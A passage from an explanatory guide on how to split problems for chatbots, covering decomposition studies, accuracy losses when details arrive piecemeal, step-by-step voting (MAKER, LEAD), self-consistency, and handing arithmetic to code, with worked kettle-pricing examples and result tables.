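The benefit of splitting a problem depends on how badly the model does without a split. A model might divide a problem into two halves correctly 98% of the time and merge the two answers correctly 95% of the time. If it solves the whole problem only 60% of the time but each half 90% of the time, splitting raises its accuracy to 75%. If it solves the whole problem 95% of the time and each half 99% of the time, splitting lowers its accuracy to 91%.

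Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) predicted a crossover of this kind in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* and looked for it in Llama 3 70B. Their method asks the model whether a problem is small enough to solve directly. If it is not, the model divides it and treats each part the same way. The model labels the parts so that one can refer to another's result, and finally merges the solutions. For comparison, the researchers had the model solve each problem whole several times and choose the most consistent answer, so that both methods used a similar amount of computing.

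On a task similar to the last-letter one, splitting became the better method when the list reached somewhere between 20 and 50 words, if the prompts contained examples of the same task. If they contained only examples of other tasks, splitting became better between 10 and 20 words. When the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, splitting became better between five and seven words. Splitting also took less time.

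These figures are averages over 100 problems of each size, all on simple, regular tasks. The sizes apply to one model from 2024, and a reasoning model can probably manage much longer lists before splitting helps. The more useful lesson is that a user gains little, and may lose something, by dividing a question that the chatbot already answers reliably.

### Training models to divide problems

A model does not necessarily divide problems well when told to. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted a range of models to list subproblems, then prompted them again to solve those subproblems and then the original problem. On competition mathematics, most models did worse this way than with an ordinary chain of thought.

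The researchers then trained two small models. Training rewarded a list of subproblems if it helped the model reach a correct solution, and rewarded the solution if the final answer was right. They had to require at least three subproblems, because otherwise the model learned to go straight to the original problem without writing any useful ones. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

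| Model | Chain of thought | Divide and conquer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on hard problems only | 49.9% | 51.3% |

The second column shows the model trained on chains of thought, and the third shows the model trained to divide problems, except before training, when both are the same model. Liang and colleagues emphasise the 8.6-percentage-point lead in the fourth row, but much of that lead arose because training on chains of thought made Qwen3-4B worse. The model trained to divide problems scored only 3.4 points higher than the untrained model using a chain of thought. When both versions trained on hard problems, the lead was only 1.4 points. Training clearly improved the models' ability to divide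 problems, but the advantage over a well-trained chain of thought was small.

The case for splitting a request is stronger when it contains several separate jobs. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that call outside programs to carry out a user's requests. In long conversations, Qwen3-8B spent much of its reasoning reconsidering what it had already written and very little on dividing the task. They call this "lazy reasoning". Accuracy fell as they combined more subtasks into one request and rose when they divided the requests by hand.

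They then trained the model on examples in which it had divided a task and solved the parts. Accuracy on conversations with several turns rose from 33.0% to 63.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 36.6% to 67.4% for the larger Qwen3-14B. On one group of simpler requests, the 8B model's accuracy fell slightly, from 88.8% to 86.4%. These figures are averages over a standard test. The paper also illustrates the change with one example, in which the original model reconsiders repeatedly and answers wrongly, while the trained model lists subtasks and completes them. A single example doesn't show how often this difference occurs or how much reasoning it saves.

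The model had the correct solutions when it divided the training tasks, and Xu and colleagues describe these solutions as the most critical factor in getting good divisions. A user with a new problem has no such solution. The results are therefore stronger evidence for dividing a request than for trusting a model to find the division.

### How a split goes wrong

A bad split can give a wrong answer even if the chatbot solves every part correctly. Suppose the user first asks for a price that gives a 25% margin on a kettle costing €18.50 plus 7% duty, and gets €26.39. The user then asks for the freight per sellable kettle, which is €1.39, and adds the two to get €27.78. At this price the shop earns no margin on the freight and does not recover the cost of the broken kettles, because the user set the price before working out the full cost. A list of dependencies guards against this by showing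 that the price depends on the cost per sellable kettle, which in turn depends on the total cost.

A condition can also get lost when the user splits a problem into separate prompts. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues deliberately gave the model only the current subproblem, which kept the prompts short but meant that each description had to contain all the necessary data. If the user asks for the cost per kettle and gives the total of €5,062.80 and the 240 kettles ordered, but leaves out that 15 are broken, the chatbot can't account for the broken ones, and its answer will still look correct.

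Some conditions apply to every part of a problem. If the shopkeeper with 200 invoices sends them in batches of 20, the new tax rate has to go into all ten prompts. A chatbot that receives it only in the first may use the old rate in the other nine. It is safer to keep such conditions in a short block of text and paste it at the top of each prompt.

A wrong result affects any later prompt that uses it. If A comes out as €5,602.80, with two digits swapped, the chatbot will correctly calculate a unit cost of €24.90 and a selling price of €33.20 from the wrong total. The new chats contain none of the working behind that total, so the chatbot has nothing to compare it with. Starting a new chat removes faulty reasoning, but not a wrong number that the user copies into it. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that mistakes in subproblems often carried over when the model merged the solutions.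 When they added an instruction to fix any errors found while merging, the model recovered from some of them. The instruction can only help if the merging prompt includes enough of the original problem to reveal the error. In the kettle example, the user should check the total cost before using it, since C and D both depend on it.

Errors can also occur at the last step, when the partial results are combined. Zhou and colleagues examined the word lists that the model got wrong and found that it had usually identified the right letters but dropped or repeated one when joining them. In one case, it correctly reached "dte" but failed to add the final "w". Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands in the longest SCAN test, and in seven of them the model treated "after" as "and". It worked out the actions for both halves of the command but put them in the wrong order. A user who combines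 results by hand can make similar mistakes, especially with many results, so it helps to give each one a label and a unit.

### Revealing the question piece by piece

People often start a conversation with a rough request and add the details later. Someone might ask what to charge for some kettles, give the purchase price in the next message, and mention three messages later that some are broken. Adding details this way makes the chatbot's answers less accurate, even though it resembles dividing the problem into small pieces, which can make them more accurate.

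Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 tasks that included school mathematics, programming and writing summaries. They divided each set of instructions into short pieces, and another model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the chatbot must work out how long he needs to have 60. A chatbot that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

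The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell from about 90% with the full instructions to 65% when the details came in pieces. The study also reports a 39% drop, which is an average of relative losses across the models and tasks, not a change in percentage points. The table shows the average scores of five models on the mathematics problems.

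| Model | Full question | All the pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |

When the models received the same short pieces as a list (middle column), they did almost as well as with the original question, so the wording isn't the main cause of the drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which are reasoning models, lost about as much as the others when the pieces came separately.

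Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's best and worst results. The best results fell by about 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then kept those answers when new facts contradicted them. They also relied too heavily on the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models the researchers tested with different numbers of pieces.

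The simulated users were simpler than real ones. Few people would reveal one small fact per message, and the models had no warning that more details would follow. However, the scoring favoured the piecemeal conversations. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that a model got credit for its best attempt anywhere in the conversation, but it had only one attempt at the full question. The simulated users also never changed their minds or gave wrong information.

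Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two ways of asking in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, a model failed a task it had solved with the full instructions or, on tasks with graded scores, lost at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss varied by model and task. The study limited replies to 1,000 tokens, so the results may not apply to a chatbot with a long thinking mode.

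Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss came from the model's own earlier replies. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The final scores rose by only 0.027 on average, which suggests that blanking out a model's earlier replies would do little for most conversations. Some individual replies mattered much more. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the result. These conversations were chosen because they had failed, and each offered several chances to find an improvement, so that percentage does not describe ordinary chats.

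### Dividing the solution instead of the question

A subproblem gives the chatbot everything it needs for a complete answer, and later facts do not change that answer. For example, the kettles cost €5,062.80 in total whatever margin the shop wants. When a question arrives in pieces, the chatbot cannot give a final answer until it has the last piece, and later pieces may make any earlier answer wrong. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) makes the same distinction. In a chain of thought, the model has the full task from the start and its steps build towards the answer, whereas in a conversation that delivers the question in pieces, no single message contains enough information.

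An experiment with translation supports this explanation. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a ten-sentence German document, two sentences at a time, and asked for a translation of everything received so far. Neither model did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document at once. The models could translate each pair of sentences without any information from later messages. The experiment covered only one task and two models, and the score mainly measured the wording of individual sentences, but it shows that splitting a task across several messages does not have to lower accuracy.

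Training can also remove most of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait or ask for missing details, and then to answer as they would have if all the details had come in one message. Their accuracy on piecemeal mathematics problems rose to between 92% and 100% of their original single-message accuracy. The models therefore already had the necessary mathematical ability. Commercial chatbots may lose this weakness as developers train against it, but the losses that Li and colleagues measured show that they still had it in September 2026.

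Until then, a user should put all the requirements in one message. If they have already come out over a long conversation, repeating them at the end of the same chat helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when the details came in pieces, 76.6% when a final message repeated them all, and 93.0% when it got the original instructions in one message. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the result to a new chat. The user should read the summary before moving it, because the chatbot may have listed its own assumptions as requirements.

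The list of dependencies is useful when a new fact turns up halfway through. Suppose the shopkeeper finds five more broken kettles after working out the price. The total cost in A does not change, but B falls to 220, so C and D need new answers. The cost of each sellable kettle becomes €23.01 and the price €30.68. The shopkeeper can correct the original problem statement and rerun the prompts for C and D in new chats, instead of explaining the change in the old one.

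## How small to make the pieces, and voting on each one

Dividing a long task into smaller pieces leaves less room for errors to build up within each one, but it adds handovers, and each handover can lose information. Having the chatbot do each piece several times and comparing the answers can catch some of the remaining errors. In November 2025, researchers used the smallest possible pieces and repeated answers to complete a task of over a million steps without a mistake. In March 2026, another team found that a similar combination failed on a puzzle with fewer than 200 steps.

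### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed at about eight disks. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and did not let it run code. For every move, a program went through the same procedure:

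1. Send the model the rules, the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and ask for one move and the position it leads to.
2. Discard any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
3. Keep asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. Start a new call for the next move, passing on only the winning move and position.

The solution method in the prompt has two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

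Before the full run, the researchers tried several models on a random sample of moves. Some small models made about as few mistakes as reasoning models, and error rates did not rise noticeably with more disks. The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini for its low cost and set k to 3. The run needed more than three million answers, and three votes settled nearly all the moves. In *Cracking the Million-Step Problem with Multi-Agent AI System*, kenhuangus puts the cost at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move, but names the wrong model.

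GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on about one move in 1,000 when its answer was short, but on about one in ten when the answer ran past roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake and then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

One move took 18 votes to decide. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model read one peg in the reverse order. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and placed disk 13 on it, although disk 2 was on top. The correct answer eventually won, but Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why this move was so much harder than the others.

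### How voting changes the odds

Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ from one another are easier to outvote. The right answer is then the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This is because swapping the right and wrong votes in any series that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first series has k more right votes and k fewer wrong votes than the second, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins.

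The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle with a step accuracy of 99%.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes an error on one move about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows slowly as the task gets longer. It depends much more on step accuracy, as the next table shows for a 95% chance of a perfect run.

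| Step accuracy | Lead needed for 300 steps | Lead needed for 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 22 | 42 |

The average number of votes per step is about k / (2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the step accuracy. At 99% accuracy, reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes, while at 60%, reaching a lead of 42 takes about 210.

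When p is below one half, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and requiring a larger lead makes it more likely still. With p = 0.4, the right answer wins 40% of the time with one vote, 23% with a lead of three, 12% with a lead of five and 2% with a lead of ten.

### The case for one-step pieces

Meyerson and colleagues give two reasons for making the pieces as small as possible. A short prompt contains nothing to distract the model, and short answers are easy to compare. In a piece with m steps, two answers count as the same only if they match at every step, which becomes rare as m grows. For a given lead, the cost is proportional to

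1 / p^(m − 1).

If each step is 99% accurate, pieces of ten steps cost only 9% more than single steps, but pieces of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much and pieces of 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much. The formula leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call, which larger pieces would reduce. It is therefore a strong argument against very large pieces, but a weak one for choosing single steps over pieces of ten.

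### Checkers Jumping and its hard steps

Checkers Jumping, another puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues used, is played on a single row of cells. A puzzle of size N has N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can never move back.

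With one checker of each colour, the row starts as R _ B. The red checker slides right to give _ R B, the blue one jumps over it to give B R _, and the red one slides right again to give B _ R. With N checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 3 for N = 1, 143 for N = 11 and 323 for N = 17.

*LEAD* tested models on this puzzle with the solution method in the prompt. In one set-up, the model made a single move per call, and the first answer to lead by three votes won. In the other, the model also looked eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed. The table shows how many attempts, usually out of 50, solved the whole puzzle.

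| Model | Size | Moves | One-step pieces with voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
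| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

Voting did much worse here than the formula predicts. Without voting, o4-mini solved 14% of the size-11 puzzles, which corresponds to about 98.6% accuracy per step if accuracy is constant. At that accuracy, requiring a three-vote lead at each step should have let it solve nearly all of them, but it solved 76%.

The formula fails because the errors were not spread evenly across moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On these hard steps, voting tends to select the wrong move.

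Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate on 167 moves and 40% accurate on one, for an average of 99.5%. If it were 99.5% accurate on every move, voting on each move until one answer led by three votes would almost certainly get all 168 right. The actual chance is about 23%, because voting picks the wrong answer on the hard move 77% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten votes reduces the chance to 2%.

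GPT-5.2's results also show that length was not the main obstacle. With one-step pieces and voting, it nearly always solved sizes 14 and 16 but mostly failed at 13, 15 and 17. It did better on a puzzle with 288 moves than on one with 195, presumably because the shorter one contained a harder position.

Most of o4-mini's errors came from writing down the new position rather than choosing the move. On two of its hardest steps, it typically omitted one checker from a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker. Transformers have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, which may also explain why the Tower of Hanoi was easier, since every disk has its own number. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers or the cells but did not test this.

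### Looking several moves ahead

When each piece is a single step, a call ends before the consequences of a wrong move appear, and the next call treats the wrong position as correct. The lookahead method in *LEAD* first samples a single move several times, usually as many times as the size of the puzzle. If all the answers match, it accepts the move. If they differ, it generates the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It rejects any series that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the current move by vote.

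A different starting point can make a hard step easy. In the size-15 puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Combining answers from neighbouring starting points was the most important part of the method. Without it, o4-mini's success rate fell from 56% to 4% at size 12 and from 76% to zero at size 13.

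Lookahead uses many tokens. At size 12, o4-mini used about 5.6 million tokens per attempt with lookahead, compared with 1.3 million with voting and 0.4 million with single answers. Lookahead can also make easy steps slightly harder, and Qwen3-235B did better without it at size 14.

Even unanimous answers were sometimes wrong. At size 17, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong move all 17 times, so the researchers used 70 votes instead, drawn from a stored set of 70 answers per move. The extra votes made disagreement more likely, which triggered lookahead more often, but raised the total to about 44 million tokens per attempt.

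GPT-5.2 was also an exception to the rule that smaller pieces are more reliable. In another test, the model made as many moves as it could in one reply, then continued from that position in a new prompt. On the larger puzzles, it did better this way than with one move per call and no voting. The researchers think it often started from an easy position and then got through the hard steps that followed, so where a piece begins can matter as much as its length.

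### How far the two studies conflict

The two results are compatible. Meyerson and colleagues say their method requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step, and Checkers Jumping breaks this condition. They also warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the answers have less in common. They tested sample moves before paying for the full run and found that the Tower of Hanoi met the condition.

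*LEAD* did not test all of MAKER, because its version of voting left out the rule for discarding suspicious answers. The researchers doubt that this rule could catch errors the model makes confidently and consistently. But a simple format check might have caught many of the errors in this case. MAKER rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar check that counts the checkers would reject a row missing one red checker. It would not help with a hard step where the wrong answer looks valid.

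Both studies supplied the solution method and fixed the size of the steps in advance, so their main results do not show that a model can find a good way to split a problem. Meyerson and colleagues report one small trial in which GPT-4.1-mini split the problems itself, with votes on both the split and the answers. It solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. This is encouraging, but many textbooks explain the standard way to divide a multiplication, so the method may have been in the model's training data. Liang and colleagues found that most models did worse on competition mathematics when they had to list subproblems first.

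### Pieces of intermediate size

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a formula for piece size. Suppose each extra step in the context raises the error rate by g, and each handover adds a risk of h. In pieces of m steps, the growing context adds about gm/2 to the error rate per step, and the handovers add h/m. The total is smallest when

m = √(2h / g).

If g is 0.2% and h is 2%, the best size is between four and five steps. Pieces of five add about 0.9 percentage points to the error rate per step, compared with 2.1 for single steps or pieces of 20. MAKER's single steps fit the formula too. The next call needs only the position of the disks, which can be handed over without losing anything, so h is close to zero.

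Anchan and Sen tested the idea on a task much like the account with 300 transactions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning set to low, kept a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and refunds. Some entries referred to an earlier transaction only by its number. The model either worked through the whole list in one conversation or handled five transactions at a time, ending each piece with a note for the next. The note contained the balance, any amounts on hold and the last 12 transactions.

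| Transactions | Correct final balance, one conversation | Correct final balance, pieces of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting helped at every length, but most of the longer lists still ended with the wrong balance. Anchan and Sen chose pieces of five before taking any measurements and tried no other size, so the test does not show that five is best. Their estimate of the loss per handover was also too uncertain to rule out zero.

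Splitting the work into pieces reduced the input, because in a single conversation the model rereads the whole conversation so far before each new transaction. With 100 transactions, the single conversation used about 2 million input tokens and the pieces used about 0.2 million, while the output was about the same. With 20 transactions, however, the notes doubled the output.

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, found a similar but less certain result for tax decisions. Santos divided working out value added tax into five subtasks, such as finding the right country and looking up the rate. One model call handling all five got 72% of the answers right, two or three calls got 83%, and five separate calls got 77%. The study used only 40 invented cases, each repeated five times, and the lead of two or three calls over five did not meet the standard Santos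 had set in advance. Inserting one false but plausible record harmed the finest splits most, because later calls had less of the original case to compare it with.

### Voting on whole answers

A user can also ask the whole question several times and take the most common final answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early test in which using 40 answers per question raised the score of Google's PaLM on school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

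This kind of vote can succeed even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers differ. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, the right answer will usually win. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, it will nearly always win a large vote.

Shared errors of the second kind are common on difficult questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 answers from two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because that chance increased greatly on a few questions. Even on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the majority was right only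 about half the time.

Reasoning can make agreement between answers a weaker sign that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 49% of the time with thinking and 30% without. Voting over eight answers instead of taking one raised average accuracy on those problems by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for other models. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

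Asking different chatbots does not guarantee independent answers either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the hard steps were largely different for each model. A second chatbot may therefore be more useful for catching slips in a procedure than for correcting an error that many chatbots share.

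Even a weak correlation between answers limits what extra votes can add. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that n answers with a correlation of γ are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. If γ is 0.1, five answers are worth 3.6, 20 are worth 6.9 and 1,000 are worth 9.9.

Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This works for a number or a name, but two correct programs may share hardly any lines. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting on five answers added only two percentage points on a set of programming tasks.

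### Using small pieces and votes by hand

MAKER needs a program to send the prompts and count the votes. With one transaction per piece and a winning lead of three votes, 300 transactions would take at least 900 prompts, so larger pieces and fewer votes are more practical for someone working by hand.

If the chatbot gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has a 74% chance of reaching the correct final balance. The user could divide the list into 30 pieces of ten, run each piece twice in separate new chats, and run it a third time only if the two results differ. If errors are independent, this raises the chance to about 99% and takes about 61 prompts. This is worth doing only if a program can't do the job and the chatbot has already proved unreliable on the whole list.

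If line 47 refunds the payment on line 12, the piece that contains line 47 needs the amount from line 12 as well as the latest balance.

When two answers to the same piece differ, the cause is either a chance error or a hard step. A third answer usually settles a chance error. If the answers remain divided, the results from *LEAD* suggest starting the piece a line or two earlier and asking for several lines at once. This evidence is from one puzzle, with o4-mini and GPT-5.2 set to low reasoning effort, so it may not apply to every task or to newer models.

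Discarding an answer that is much longer than the others, or in the wrong format, is better than repairing it. Counting the lines is still worthwhile when all the answers agree, because they may all have left out the same line.

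## Handing arithmetic to code and checking the answer

A chatbot that can run code can total 300 transactions with a program, which is faster than splitting the list into pieces and voting on each one. The program adds them exactly however long the list is. The chatbot can still choose the wrong formula or misread the question, so the answer needs checking, and the quickest checks take a minute with a calculator.

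### Formulas from the model, results from the program

For the shop that bought 240 kettles, a chatbot might write this Python program:

```
total_cost = 240 * 18.50 * 1.07 + 312
sellable = 240 - 15
price = total_cost / sellable / (1 - 0.25)
```

The model has to turn the words into these three lines. It must count 15 kettles as bringing in no money and divide by 0.75 to get a 25% margin. Python then does the arithmetic and gives a price of about 30.0018.

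*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this division of labour on an early OpenAI model trained on code. In what the researchers called program-aided prompting, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written as lines of Python instead of sentences. The model then wrote a program for each new problem, and the researchers ran it. Wenhu Chen and colleagues proposed a similar method, program-of-thoughts prompting, at about the same time.

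The researchers used GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and a harder version in which they replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits.

| Prompt | GSM8K | Same problems with large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Steps in words | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Steps in code | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Large numbers reduced accuracy far less when a program did the calculating. The researchers compared the model's written reasoning on 25 problems with and without large numbers. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had usually kept the right plan and failed at the arithmetic. With code, 28% of GSM8K answers were still wrong, and because Python does not make such arithmetic errors, most of these wrong answers must have come from faulty programs.

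Users no longer need to supply examples of this kind, because several chatbots now have code execution built in.

### Errors that remain in long sums

In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than the models without it. It still made some mistakes, sometimes because it did not use the tool and sometimes because it ran a program and then copied the result incorrectly.

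A model can make mistakes when copying a long result from the program's output into its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro needs about 100 tokens to report a 100-digit sum, and any of them can be wrong. A user can rule out this error by checking the figure in the reply against the output in the code panel. For a long table, it is safer to have the program save the results to a file so that the model does not have to retype them.

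### How often chatbots use a tool unasked

Some models run code on almost every mathematical problem. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, chosen because code would help with them but not fully solve them. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. The models without built-in reasoning ran code much less often.

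How often a model uses a tool also depends on how the question looks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator and let them decide when to use it. One task was to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits, and another used the PAL study's word problems with large numbers.

| Model | Used the calculator, squares | Correct, squares | Used the calculator, word problems | Correct, word problems |
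|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 100% | 95% | 56% | 59% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 56% | 35% | 5% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 97% | 2% |

Most models used the calculator when the question was plainly a calculation, but much less often when the calculation was part of a story. On the word problems, GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected its answer. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, nearly always used the calculator but could not use it properly, which turned 219 correct answers on the word problems into wrong ones. Wu and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, so a chatbot with room for long reasoning might do better.

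Small models often fail to use a calculator when they need one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a calculator as necessary if a model got a problem wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Qwen3-8B didn't use the calculator on 24% of the problems where it was necessary, and three other small models didn't use it on 70% to 75%. The models' internal values often indicated that they needed help even when they answered without it.

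Giving a model a tool can also lead it to use the tool unnecessarily. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool in 19.8% of tests where none of the available tools was relevant.

A chatbot can use a short program to find solutions it might otherwise miss. In one puzzle, the task is to find every choice of digits A to E for which ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320, where A is not zero and letters may share a digit. One solution is 14754, because 14,754 + 4,754 + 754 + 54 + 4 = 20,320. *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that the free version of ChatGPT missed some of the seven solutions. A paid version found them all by writing a program that tried every possibility. Written reasoning can work here too, since one reader got the right answer from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

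The simplest precaution is to ask for the tool by name, as in "Calculate this with Python, and show the code and its output." Even then, a model may begin the calculation in words or redo it by hand after the program has finished. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes both behaviors. If the hand calculation and the program disagree on plain arithmetic, the program's output is almost certainly right.

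### What code cannot fix

If the last line of the kettle program multiplies by 1.25 instead of dividing by 0.75, Python will give €28.13 without warning. The program has calculated a 25% mark-up correctly, but the shop asked for a margin. Python also can't detect that a freight bill was in dollars, or that a new tax rate came into force last month.

The results from Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-OSS-120B got 99% of the squares right but only 65% of the word problems, where it had to work out what to calculate as well as decide whether to use the calculator. Gemma 3 27B used the calculator on 94% of the word problems and still got only 56% right.

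Models can also use code in place of an argument that the problem requires. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that code raised models' average accuracy on a set of competition problems from 37.8% to 43.3%. They then had GPT-5 look for errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Arithmetic errors were less common when the models used code, but unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions were more common. In a typical error, a model tested many cases with a program and treated the pattern as proven.

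The formula n² + n + 41 shows why it is risky to trust a pattern after testing only some cases. It gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that stops at 39 finds no exception. At 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Testing is a proof only if the program covers every case, as it did in the digit puzzle, which has only 90,000 five-digit numbers to try.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to treat code output as a hint and derive the answer mathematically. The judge then preferred the model's reasoning more often, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The instruction is therefore more useful to someone who needs a proof than to someone who only needs the number.

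### Four checks in order of cost

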